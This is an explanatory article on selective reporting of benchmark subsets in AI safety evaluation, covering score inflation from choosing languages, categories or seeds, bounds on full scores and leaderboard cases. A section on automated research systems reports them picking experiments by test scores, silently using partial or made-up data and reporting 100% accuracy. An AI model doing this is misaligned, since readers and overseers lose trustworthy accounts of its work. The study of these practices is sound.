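# Selective reporting of benchmark subsets in AI safety research

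## What it means to report part of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Most AI safety benchmarks come in parts, such as different languages, different kinds of harm, or separate portions for practice and the final test. Researchers often run only some of these parts, or publish only some of the results. They are reporting selectively when they choose which parts to publish based on the scores. The published score can then make a model or a safety method look better than the full results would, or worse if the researchers set out to raise an alarm.

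### One model, several true scores

Suppose the makers of a benchmark write 1,000 harmful requests in English and translate each one into nine other languages. Four are widely used, such as French and Japanese. The other five, such as Telugu and Swahili, have far less text for a model to learn from. Each request belongs to one of five categories, which are groups of items about one kind of harm or behaviour: violent crime, fraud, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's safety training). The makers also divide the requests into two splits, which are parts set aside for a purpose. They publish the practice split so that developers can test as they go, and hold back the test split for the final score. Each combination of language, category and split has 100 requests, so there are 10,000 in all.

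The score is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. One invented model gets these refusal rates on the test split, in per cent:

| | Violent crime | Fraud | Privacy | Copyright | Jailbreaks | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99 | 97 | 95 | 94 | 85 | 94.0 |
| Each of the four other widely used languages | 96 | 92 | 90 | 91 | 71 | 88.0 |
| Each of the five less-resourced languages | 84 | 76 | 74 | 76 | 40 | 70.0 |
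| All ten languages | 90.3 | 84.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 56.9 | 79.6 |

A subset is any part of a benchmark that someone scores or reports separately, and this model's refusal rate depends on which subset is reported. The rate is 79.6% on the whole test split, 94% in English, 89.2% across the five widely used languages, and 85.3% across all ten languages excluding jailbreaks. If the developer tuned the model against the practice split and it scores 84.4% there, pooling the two splits gives 82%, the only figure here that doesn't come from a subset. An admirer could report 99% (violent crime in English) and a critic 40% (jailbreaks in Telugu) without inventing a number.

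*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025) describes a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons with twelve hazard categories, a practice set and a hidden set. Its first full version covered only US English, with French, Chinese and Hindi planned. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes tested two models in ten languages and five harm categories. A refusal rate is a rough measure even when it covers the whole benchmark, because the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. The institutes therefore counted acceptable responses as well as refusals.

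### Omission, disclosure and selection

Three questions apply to any partial score: what the authors left out, whether they told the reader, and whether they chose the subset after seeing the results. These questions are easy to confuse, and many careless accusations come from confusing them.

A reader who knows the full benchmark can usually tell what was left out, but not whether the omission raised or lowered the score. In the joint exercise, safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English. On privacy, however, the share of acceptable answers was lower in English than in the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and about 14 for the other. A team that published only its English privacy results would have understated both models' performance. Omissions also undermine comparisons. The Cantonese test set covered only privacy and intellectual property, so Cantonese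 had no score for jailbreaks, where safeguards were weakest overall.

A disclosed subset is a partial result reported with a statement of which part of the benchmark was used and how it was chosen. A good example is *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, which used 100 prompts per benchmark and language and lists in its appendix how many came from each category. Vij and colleagues come close to this standard. They warn that languages with only partial translations "may have been excluded from the top-line figures", but leave the reader to work out which ones. Silent subsetting, a term from Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), means reporting a result on part of a benchmark without saying so, or without saying how the part was chosen. A paper that says only "we used 200 prompts"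 therefore meets the definition, because it gives the subset's size but not how the prompts were selected.

Selective subset reporting means choosing which subsets of a benchmark to report based on their scores. Omitting a subset, even without saying so, is not by itself selective reporting. Medicine adopted the same test long ago. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* defines selective reporting within a study as selection "on the basis of the results" from the variables that researchers originally recorded.

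It matters whether a team chooses its subset before or after seeing the scores, because a later choice can depend on them. Suppose a benchmark covers ten languages, and a team that reads only English decides in advance to test only in English. If the model scores 94%, that result is narrow but is a fair measurement of English, and the team would have published 60% had the model scored 60%. A second team tests all ten languages and publishes only the best score. It also reports 94% for English, but it would have reported Japanese had that score been higher. This procedure produces a flattering number for almost any model. Disclosing the subset doesn't fix this, because "we report results in English" is true of both teams. The second team would have to disclose the nine results it dropped.

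The two teams' papers could be identical, so readers can seldom detect selection from a published paper. The difference is in the run logs, or in somebody's memory of a meeting. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how well such flaws can be detected in papers written by AI systems that carry out research automatically. They had a language model check for four kinds of flaw, including favourable choice of benchmarks and selection after seeing the results. Its judgments were correct 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. In one run, the researchers found by reading the code that the system had tested its method on only a subset of the data, which the resulting paper did not mention. Human researchers may behave differently, and they rarely leave such complete logs, so an outsider checking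 their work probably has less evidence.

Reviewers of clinical trials face the same gap. In *Beneficial and harmful effects of antidepressants versus placebo*, a plan for a review of antidepressant trials, the reviewers expected to rate most trials as raising "some concerns" about selective reporting, because researchers' original intentions are so often unavailable. The rating means that nobody can rule out selective reporting, not that anyone is accused of it, and most partial safety scores warrant the same judgment.

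### Good reasons for a partial run

There are often innocent reasons to run only part of a benchmark. Cost is the most common, at least for tests of agents, models that work through a task over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair problems, *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) puts a complete run at about $225 and a run on a fifth of the tasks at $41 to $80, depending on which tasks the testers choose. Their choice also changes which failures they see. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one run of a frontier model on the same benchmark at several hundred dollars, and a team may want dozens of runs while it develops a system. Moghadasi and Ghaderi consider it rational to run a subset in these conditions, but wrong to hide it.

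I don't think that excuse applies to every safety benchmark. Many consist of single questions with single answers, and even translating them is now cheap.

 

In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) projected that machine-translating seven benchmarks (more than 2,000 items) into eleven languages would cost about $97. Having native speakers check the translations would cost much more.

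Bad translations are another reason to drop items. Translation models have safety training too, so they may refuse to translate a harmful request, or soften it until it no longer tests anything. In two of the seven benchmarks, Al Sahili and colleagues had to repair 978 failed translations. This left them with 6,816 usable items out of an intended 6,820, and they published both figures. A separate check found that 1.2% of the item and language pairs it covered were still in English, and they excluded those from comparisons between languages. If they had dropped the failures without counting them, the remaining items could have been a skewed sample, because translation models are most likely to refuse or soften the requests that look most harmful.

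If the same request appears five times in slightly different words, it counts five times in the average. *Chain of Risk* (2026), for example, pools prompts from seven public datasets and removes near-duplicates, which it identifies by the number of words two prompts share as a fraction of all the words in either. The same cleaning step removes every non-English prompt, which the paper discloses. Removing duplicates leaves the question the same, but removing the other languages turns a result about harmful prompts into one about harmful prompts in English.

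Sometimes a method targets only one harm. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from a model's training data, then measured what the model still knew with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Nobody should expect that filter to remove knowledge of hacking, so a cybersecurity score would be a poor test of it. The researchers also tested general abilities, where an unwanted side effect would show up.

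Finally, some details are too dangerous to publish. For tests of chemical and biological capabilities, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

An author can know and write down each of these reasons before seeing any of the tested model's scores. But the same reasons can justify reporting only part of a benchmark just as well after the scores are known. Someone disappointed by the Telugu results may examine the Telugu translations closely, find real faults in them, and never examine the French ones as closely.

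### Its place among questionable practices

*Questionable practices in machine learning* (Leech et al., 2024) catalogues practices that fall short of fraud but still undermine a reported result. Choosing a favourable subset of a benchmark belongs among them, alongside choosing favourable benchmarks, lucky random seeds and weak baselines.

Reporting only some benchmarks is the same practice as reporting only part of one, on a larger scale. *GardenBench* (2026) describes how developers can publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and leave weaker results undisclosed. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o announcement, which included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used to announce Claude 3. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the missing four, but outsiders had no way to know.

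A method looks better when it is compared with a weak baseline than with a strong one. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes a review of 82 articles that applied machine learning to equations of fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat traditional methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. The review covers only one part of the field, and nobody has a comparable figure for the whole. *Rethinking Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (2024) acknowledges that some published research is worthless to science, "but we do not know how much".

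A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order in which a model sees its training data. If the scores follow a bell curve, an author who runs ten seeds and prints only the best will report a score about one and a half standard deviations above the average. The usual protection against picking a lucky result, which Beckham (2024) recommends in *paper thoughts*, a commentary on the catalogue, is to hold out a test set that plays no part in the choices. This guards against choices made before the final test, but not against an author who runs the final test in full and then decides which rows of the table to print.

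A selectively reported subset is also harder to catch than a lucky seed. A score that came from a lucky seed will usually fall when someone repeats the experiment with new seeds. But the invented model really does refuse 94% of harmful requests in English, so anyone who repeats the English test will get roughly 94% again.

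## How much the choice of subset can change a score

A model can score higher on one subset of a benchmark than on the whole because of luck or because of a real difference between parts of the benchmark. For example, it may happen to do well on the particular French prompts in the benchmark, or it may generally refuse more harmful requests in French than in Swahili. Adding prompts reduces the effect of luck but does not remove a real difference.

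### Luck among ten equal languages

Suppose a model's true refusal rate, meaning its rate over an endless supply of similar prompts, is 90% in all ten languages, and a team tests it on 100 prompts in each. The measured rate in each language will typically differ from the true rate by about the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of prompts. Here the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

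Each language's score is right on average. The best of the ten is too high on average, because the team picks it for being high. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of k scores lies above the true rate by an average of

k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

standard errors. In this formula φ(x) is the relative chance that one language lands at x, Φ(x)^(k−1) is the chance that all the others land below it, and the k in front is there because any of the k languages could come top. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general version, which also covers second place, third place and so on. Teichroew (1956), in *Tables of Expected Values of Order Statistics and Products of Order Statistics*, worked out the values for samples of up to 20. With ten languages, the top three lie on average 1.54, 1.00 and 0.66 standard errors above the true rate.

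Multiplying these values by the standard error and adding the true rate converts them into refusal rates, as *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains. The best single language scores about 90 + 1.54 × 3 = 94.6% on average, and the best three average about 93.2%. The bell curve is slightly inaccurate this close to 100%, and an exact calculation for the best language gives 94.3%. Having more languages to choose from would raise the best score slowly, from about 93.5% with five languages to about 95.6% with twenty.

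The standard error is inversely proportional to √n, so quadrupling the number of prompts halves the inflation. The top language's average score falls from 92.3% with 400 prompts per language to 90.5% with 10,000. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) proves the same square-root rule for leaderboards, where readers pick out the top model instead of the top language, on the assumption that the leading models are truly equal. The proof also gives a rule for choosing the number of prompts. For the ten languages, keeping the winner's inflation down to one point requires about 2,100 prompts in each.

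Few safety benchmarks are that large, and the problem seems to affect real leaderboards. Xu and colleagues examined leaderboards for 14 benchmarks and estimate that luck inflates the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points, depending on the benchmark. Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified is 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's record in 2025 were smaller than that.

Rerunning the same prompts won't expose this kind of luck. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar items. If French comes top with 95%, that score is correct as benchmark accuracy but five points too high as generalized accuracy, and it would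 fall only if the model were tested on new French prompts.

The calculation so far treats the ten languages as independent draws, which overstates the inflation for a translated benchmark. If the makers translate the same 100 requests into every language, an easy batch of requests raises all ten scores together, so the scores differ less and the team gains less by choosing among them. If the sampling errors of every pair of languages have a correlation of r, the inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.5 cuts it from 4.6 points to 3.3. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports a strong version of this effect in experiments with classifiers for tabular data. Picking the best of eleven algorithms inflated the score no more than picking the best of five, which Roth attributes to the algorithms' highly correlated errors.

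Held-out data, the usual protection against reporting a lucky seed, also protects against reporting a lucky language. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method for developers who try many prompt designs on a benchmark and report the best one. The developers freeze their shortlist of designs, then repeatedly split a fresh pool of items, using one part to weight the designs and the other to score them. A team whose model is equally safe in ten languages could likewise pick the highest-scoring language on half the prompts and report that language's score on the other half, which would average 90%.

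### How many choices an author has

There are 120 ways to pick three languages out of ten, and 1,023 ways to pick at least one. If the author can also choose among five categories of harm, there are 31,713 ways to pick at least one language and at least one category. That count leaves out the choice of whether to use the practice split, the test split or both.

These counts make the problem look worse than it is, because the 120 sets of three overlap heavily. The best set is the three highest-scoring languages, which average 93.2%, as calculated above. If the 120 sets were independent, the best would average about 94.5%.

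Testing more subsets raises the chance of finding a false improvement. Suppose a new safety method has no effect, and its developers compare the model's refusals with and without it in ten languages. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring an improvement, the chance of at least one false "significant" improvement to report in the abstract is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With a true refusal rate of 90% and separate samples of 100 prompts, that improvement would appear as a gain of roughly seven percentage points or more. Testing each of the five categories separately in each language makes 50 tests and raises the chance to 92%. These figures assume independent tests. Shared prompts usually make the results correlated, which lowers the chance of at least one false improvement.

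A standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the ten languages then has to pass at the 0.5% level, and the chance of any false improvement stays at or below 5%. But readers can't apply the correction to a paper that reports only Swahili, because they don't know there were ten tests.

### Real differences between languages

Now suppose the model refuses 95% of harmful requests in nine languages and 55% in the tenth. The mean is (9 × 95 + 55)/10 = 91%. If the authors drop the weak language, the mean becomes 95%. That gain of four points is about the size of the gain from picking the luckiest of ten equal languages, but it behaves quite differently as the benchmark grows:

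| Prompts per language | Ten equal languages: report the best one | Ten equal languages: report the best three | One weak language: drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +4.6 points | +3.2 | +4.0 |
| 400 | +2.3 | +1.6 | +4.0 |
| 1,600 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +4.0 |
| 10,000 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +4.0 |

Scoring on fresh prompts doesn't correct the score either. If researchers use half the prompts to find the weak language, drop it, and score the other nine languages on the remaining half, they will still report 95%.

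Roth's experiments separate the effect of luck from that of real differences between model configurations. Roth chose the best of ten configurations by their scores on the test data and measured the gain in AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) over a configuration picked at random. The gain was 0.053 on samples of 2,000 rows, 0.039 on 10,000 and 0.035 on 100,000, so most of it remained with fifty times as much data, though fewer datasets were large enough for the bigger samples. The gain from picking the best-scoring random seed nearly disappeared over the same range. Assuming that seeds differ only by luck, Roth estimates that real differences accounted for 12% of the gain from choosing a configuration at 2,000 rows and 92% at 100,000. The same arithmetic applies to language models, although they may behave differently from the tabular classifiers Roth tested.

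That lasting part of the gain is useful to someone choosing a model, because they can deploy the better configuration. A safety team that picks its best languages gets no such benefit, because the model's users will go on writing in all ten.

A reader with all ten scores can roughly tell luck from real differences by their spread. With 100 prompts per language and a true rate of 90% in each, the scores should have a standard deviation of about 3 points. In the example with one weak language it is about 12, far more than luck would produce. Keller and colleagues show how statistical models can more formally divide the variation in benchmark results among its sources. These methods don't work on the three best scores alone, because selecting them removes most of the spread.

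### The mean and the worst language

Dropping the weak language raises the score from 91% to 95%, but it leaves out half of the harmful requests that the model answers. For every 100 requests in each language, the model answers 45 in the weak language and 45 across the other nine combined.

The claim being made determines whether the mean or the worst language matters more. Someone estimating how often the model will answer harmful requests in ordinary use needs an average weighted by how much people use each language. If 1% of harmful requests arrive in the weak language, the weighted refusal rate is 94.6%, and leaving that language out hardly changes it.

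Many safety claims are about people who are trying to get a harmful answer, and these people choose the language. An attacker who knows the model's weakest language faces a refusal rate of 55%, whatever the mean, and needs little more than a translation tool to use it. The same applies to categories, since someone who wants help with fraud isn't hindered by the model's refusals to help with violent crime. For such claims, the weakest subset is closer to the real result than the mean is, and it's also the subset that an author under pressure has most reason to leave out.

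An attacker who doesn't know which language is weakest can try the same request in all ten. If refusals in different languages were independent, a model that refuses 95% of requests in nine languages and 55% in the tenth would refuse all ten attempts about 35% of the time (0.95^9 × 0.55). A model that refuses 90% in every language would also refuse all ten about 35% of the time (0.9^10). In practice, a request refused in French will often be refused in Japanese too, so the attacker would probably succeed less often than this. But at least 45% of requests would still get through the first model, compared with at least 10% for the second, because that many get through in its weakest language alone.

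Luck also affects the worst score. If ten languages are equally safe, with a true rate of 90%, the lowest will score around 85% by chance. Xu and colleagues describe the same effect at the bottom of leaderboards, where scores tend to be too low. A critic who publishes only the worst language's score can therefore exaggerate a weakness or report one that doesn't exist. Testing that language again on new prompts can check for this, because its score will tend to rise if the true rate is 90% but stay low if it is 55%.

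### What a partial score leaves open

A reader who sees only part of a benchmark can still work out the range in which the full score must lie. Let f be the share of the benchmark that the authors report, with every item counting equally, and let s be the score on that share. The reported part contributes fs to the full score. The missing part contributes nothing if the model failed every item in it, and 1 − f if the model passed them all. So

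fs ≤ full score ≤ fs + (1 − f).

If a paper reports 97% on three of ten languages that each have the same number of test items, the score on all ten could be anywhere from 29.1% (0.3 × 97%), if the model scores 0% on the other seven, to 99.1%, if it scores 100% on them.

Economists use this bound for surveys in which some people don't answer. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, illustrates it with a study of whether homeless people have a home six months later, in which interviewers could find only some of them again. Molinari proves that the data alone support no narrower range. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, points out that the width of the range is exactly the share of missing data, and that collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it. A team that ran a million prompts in its three languages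 would still have a range 70 points wide.

The model almost certainly refuses some requests in the other seven languages, so the formula is more useful for calculating how high its score there would have to be to match a rival's. Suppose a rival model scores 91% on all ten languages. To match it, the model with 97% on three would have to average (0.91 − 0.291)/0.7, or about 88%, on the seven that its authors left out. Readers may well have a view on whether that is likely.

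Reporting more of the benchmark narrows the range most reliably. A score of 97% on eight languages puts the full score between 77.6% and 97.6%. Outside tests can also narrow it. If the developer reports 97% on three languages and another laboratory finds 80% on five of the others, the full score lies between 69.1% and 89.1%. This works only if both name their languages. If the laboratory doesn't name its five, they might include the developer's three. The safest course is then to calculate each range separately and keep the overlap, as Manski describes for combining studies. Here the overlap runs from 40% to 90%.

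Knowing how researchers chose a subset also helps narrow the range of possible full scores, though perhaps less than one would hope. Suppose they say they ran all ten languages and published the best three, which scored 98%, 97% and 96%. None of the other seven can have scored above 96%, so the average across all ten is at most 96.3%. It could still be as low as 29.1% if the other seven all scored zero.

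Readers can narrow the range further by making assumptions, but Manski warns that stronger assumptions make the conclusions less credible. If no missing language falls below 70%, the full score is at least 78.1%. If the missing languages resemble the reported ones, the full score is 97%. Researchers call this last assumption "missing at random", and Manski considers it rarely credible unless a randomized experiment decided what went missing. It is least credible when the authors could see the scores before choosing which languages to report.

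Authors can make the assumption true by drawing three languages at random before the test. The score will then be right on average, but any one draw can be far off. In the example with one weak language, a random draw of three misses that language 70% of the time, and the paper then reports 95%. Splitting the same 300 prompts across all ten languages, with 30 in each, would cut the standard error of the overall score from about 6 points to about 1.5, and 30 prompts would be enough to reveal the weak language.

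Unless a paper reports results for every language, they put no useful bound on the score for the worst one. If a paper reports a 95% refusal rate in each of nine languages out of ten, the mean across all ten must be between 85.5% and 95.5%, but the rate in the tenth could still be zero.

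## Experiments that choose the evidence on purpose

Several research groups have taken a full set of results, picked out favourable parts on purpose, and measured how much the conclusion changed. They worked with language tests, forecasting methods, tabular data and a public ranking of chatbots. None used a safety benchmark or counted how often safety researchers select results this way, so their experiments show only how much such selection can distort a conclusion.

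### Changing the winner by changing the tasks

An early experiment used SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight tasks that was the standard test of language understanding in 2021. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) took the results of 55 models and ranked them again on each of the 70 possible subsets of four tasks. Six different models came first on at least one subset, and the subsets produced almost 60 different top-three rankings.

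Splitting a second benchmark by category produced similar instability. Its 19 image tasks fell into three categories: ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and tests of how a scene is laid out. Of the 32 models tested, a different one came first in each category. The scene-layout tasks put about 85% of model pairs in the same order as the full ranking. For single tasks the average was about 80%, and on some tasks the order was closer to the reverse of the full ranking. In a third benchmark, for models that read long inputs, leaving out one task was enough to move the overall winner out of first place in two of the four cases that the paper lists.

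These counts record changes in order but not the size of the gaps between models. Many of the 55 language models were variants of the same basic design, so small differences in score probably account for much of the reshuffling. Dehghani and colleagues also argue that researchers "rig the lottery" by reporting only the tasks on which their method does well. Their evidence is that the choice of tasks varies between papers. For example, some papers on learning to play Atari games used 49 games and others used 57. They did not measure how often researchers chose games to get better scores.

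In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) asked how many methods an author could present as the best by choosing which datasets to report. They ran thirteen forecasting methods, from simple statistical rules to large neural networks, on thirteen datasets. For each method, they searched for the subset of datasets on which it ranked highest. With four datasets, about the number that papers in the field use, six of the thirteen methods (46%) could come first and ten (77%) could finish in the top three. With three datasets, the numbers rose to seven and twelve. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of wrongly naming a method as the best by about 40%, but ten methods could still reach the top three.

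Two of the neural networks, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last, depending on the dataset. An author could still have shown Informer winning on five datasets, or TCN winning on six, and this would probably have convinced readers.

The figures assume an author who has every result and picks the best possible subset, so they are upper limits on the effect of selection. They don't measure intent, because Roque and colleagues also count a random choice that happens to favor a method as cherry-picking. Even with the best selection, only six of the thirteen methods could come first on a subset of four datasets. On SuperGLUE, six of 55 models (11%) could come first on a subset of four. The share of methods that selection can push to the top evidently varies a good deal between fields.

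Adding more categories does not always help. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how closely the internal workings of speech models reflect the acoustic layout of vowels in fifteen languages. Trained models beat simple descriptions of the sound spectrum by 0.0545, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Swapping some vowel categories for others, while keeping their number fixed, changed that gap by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the gap itself. Going from five categories to 28 changed it by only 0.005. These choices altered the ranking of the languages but not that of the models. Vowels are very different from harmful requests, but the result is a reason for caution when a paper calls a model safer in one language than another based on a few categories.

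### Picking the lucky run

An author can also keep the whole benchmark and choose among repeated runs. Using tabular data, Roth measured how much an author gains by training the same model with several random seeds and reporting the best one. For random forests, which combine many randomized decision trees, the best of ten seeds scored 0.016 AUC above the average seed across 1,965 datasets. The best of five scored 0.012 above the average and the best of a hundred 0.026, so each doubling of the number of seeds added about 0.003. Logistic regression gained nothing because it produces the same model with every seed.

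The size of this effect is less certain than the number of datasets suggests. Another experiment in the same paper puts the gain from ten seeds at 0.045, almost three times as much. The gain also shrank as the data grew, from 0.137 with 50 rows to 0.059 with 2,000 and 0.007 with 5,000. The square-root rule predicts a much smaller last drop, to about 0.037. Roth could use only the larger datasets for the larger samples, so the change in datasets may explain part of the drop.

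Choosing how to score the results can matter as much as choosing the run. Roth compared logistic regression with random forests on 100 datasets, using six standard measures of accuracy. On 31 of the datasets, the better method depended on the measure. An author who calculated all six could report either method as better on those datasets without changing the data or the models.

### Private entries on a public leaderboard

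A company that tests several versions of a model and publishes only one score benefits from luck as well as from real differences between the versions. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, which in 2025 was the most influential public ranking of chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each chatbot's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. A chatbot that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them.

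Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, assembled records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected a smaller sample from the site between January and March 2025 and traced the unnamed test models in it to their makers. The Arena's operators allowed some companies to test many variants at once and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the Arena in the run-up to Llama 4's release, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for vision models, and Google had ten. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only certain providers knew about the option.

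To estimate what this option is worth, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average true score of 1,200 and recorded the highest score a company would find. The paper's summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but its detailed account reports about 50 points from twenty. Testing more variants can't reduce the average gain, so at least one figure must be wrong or come from a different set-up.

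If the variants' measured scores follow a bell curve, gaining 100 points by picking the best of ten requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. Gaining 50 points from the best of twenty requires only about 27. Real Arena scores for new models had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 from luck alone. Picking the best of ten identical variants would then gain about 17 points. To produce either published gain, the variants would therefore also have to differ in real strength, and they would have to differ a lot to produce the 100-point gain.

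The researchers then tried it on the Arena itself. In March 2025 they entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the operators. One entry scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models from other companies or laboratories between them. The difference is well within the margins of error, but an author who can discard the lower score still benefits from it. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been serious candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is closer to what the 50-point simulation implies than to the 100-point one, but two pairs of entries are too few to settle it. The researchers stopped at two pairs because every entry takes up volunteer voters' time.

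Private testing can benefit users if the company releases the version that voters liked best and that version is a real improvement. But Singh and colleagues point out that the Arena did not guarantee that the released version would be the same as the ranked one. Even when the two match, competitors with only one entry are still at a disadvantage. In another simulation, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because the weaker family's maker could choose among several private scores.

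Private entries also collect real visitors' prompts, which are valuable for training. When the researchers entered three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a closely related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

The evidence is strong that companies left out results and that this was not disclosed, but weaker that they chose their best scores to publish. The researchers had no access to the scores of Meta's private variants, so they could not show that Meta published its highest score, or how much it gained if it did. They also have a stake in the result, because many of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the Arena. They began the study because one of those models seemed to appear in fewer contests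 than its rivals. After they raised this with the Arena's operators in November 2024, the operators published a policy in December that promised consistent treatment, which Singh and colleagues considered insufficient. They want the Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on private entries, such as three at a time.

### Research systems that choose for themselves

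Automated research systems can be asked to make the same decision a thousand times, which is not possible with a human researcher. Luo and colleagues did this with two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have seen it in training. They built 20 benchmarks of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names, and asked each system to choose four.

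When the list gave only the benchmarks' names, The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly among five levels of difficulty, with 18.0% of its choices at the easiest level. That share rose to 47.1% when the list also gave the best previous score on each benchmark. High previous scores were the only sign that a benchmark was easy. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for benchmarks with high previous scores. In 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four benchmarks on the list, whatever they were.

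Both systems made these choices before running any experiments, so the choices could not depend on their own results. A separate test looked at selection after the results were in. The researchers took 20 projects and picked five candidate experiments from each, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test data alike. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else alone, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results now had the best test score. A careful researcher, who keeps test data out of such choices, would ignore the change. Each system made 200 choices under each condition:

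| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Only the test scores changed, so they must have caused the shift. This is the most direct demonstration in these experiments of selecting results because they look good. The AI Scientist v2 did this in about half of its choices.

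The systems also used subsets of the data without disclosing it, even when nothing prompted them to. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% or 30% of the test items, so that no honest method should score much above 80% or 70%. In five of its twenty runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data it was given or made up new data. Three of those runs reported 100% accuracy, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention that the data had changed. Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems were taking shortcuts to save computation, and that these happened to raise the scores.

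Neither system showed any sign of favouring accuracy measures that made its results look better. When the instructions offered two equally valid measures, Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which one came first. The two systems date from 2025 and worked on a single artificial task, so newer ones may behave better or worse. The results also don't show how often human researchers select results, although the systems learned from papers written mostly by humans.

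### Small subsets chosen by a rule

A small part of a benchmark can give much the same ranking as the whole. Since 2021, researchers have tried to reverse the benchmark lottery by looking for such subsets. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) used 112 time series classification datasets and 35 classification methods. Their rules for choosing datasets don't use the competing methods' results. One rule represents each dataset as a list of numerical features, starts with an unusual dataset, and repeatedly adds the one least like those already chosen. With their best rule, the ranking from just five datasets had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

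Roque and colleagues needed only four datasets, one fewer than the other study's five, to make each of six forecasting methods rank first in turn. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but the number of datasets clearly matters less than how the author picks them.

These rules do not always work. For recommender systems, they preserved the ranking of methods no better than choosing datasets at random. They can also preserve most of the ranking but misplace the top method, which matters when a paper's main claim is that its method is the best. For time-series classifiers, the rule that best preserved the overall ranking did no better than random choice on a measure that depends on where the top method ranks. For language tasks, the equivalent rule did worse than random choice on that measure.

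*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes a simpler rule for AI agents: keep only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. A task that every agent solves, or that none does, can't show which agent is better. If a share p of agents solve a task, the information it gives about their relative ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Across seven benchmarks, the rule cut the number of tasks from 1,006 to 373, and the average rank correlation with the full benchmarks stayed between 0.93 and 0.95. It requires first running at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and it fails on benchmarks with few tasks of middling difficulty, such as a scientific coding benchmark that had only four.

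Random subsets did worse on average and were much less predictable. On a web-browsing benchmark, different random draws of the same size gave rank correlations from 0.54 to 0.96. Testing on a random sample is therefore reassuring only if the researchers drew one sample and kept it.

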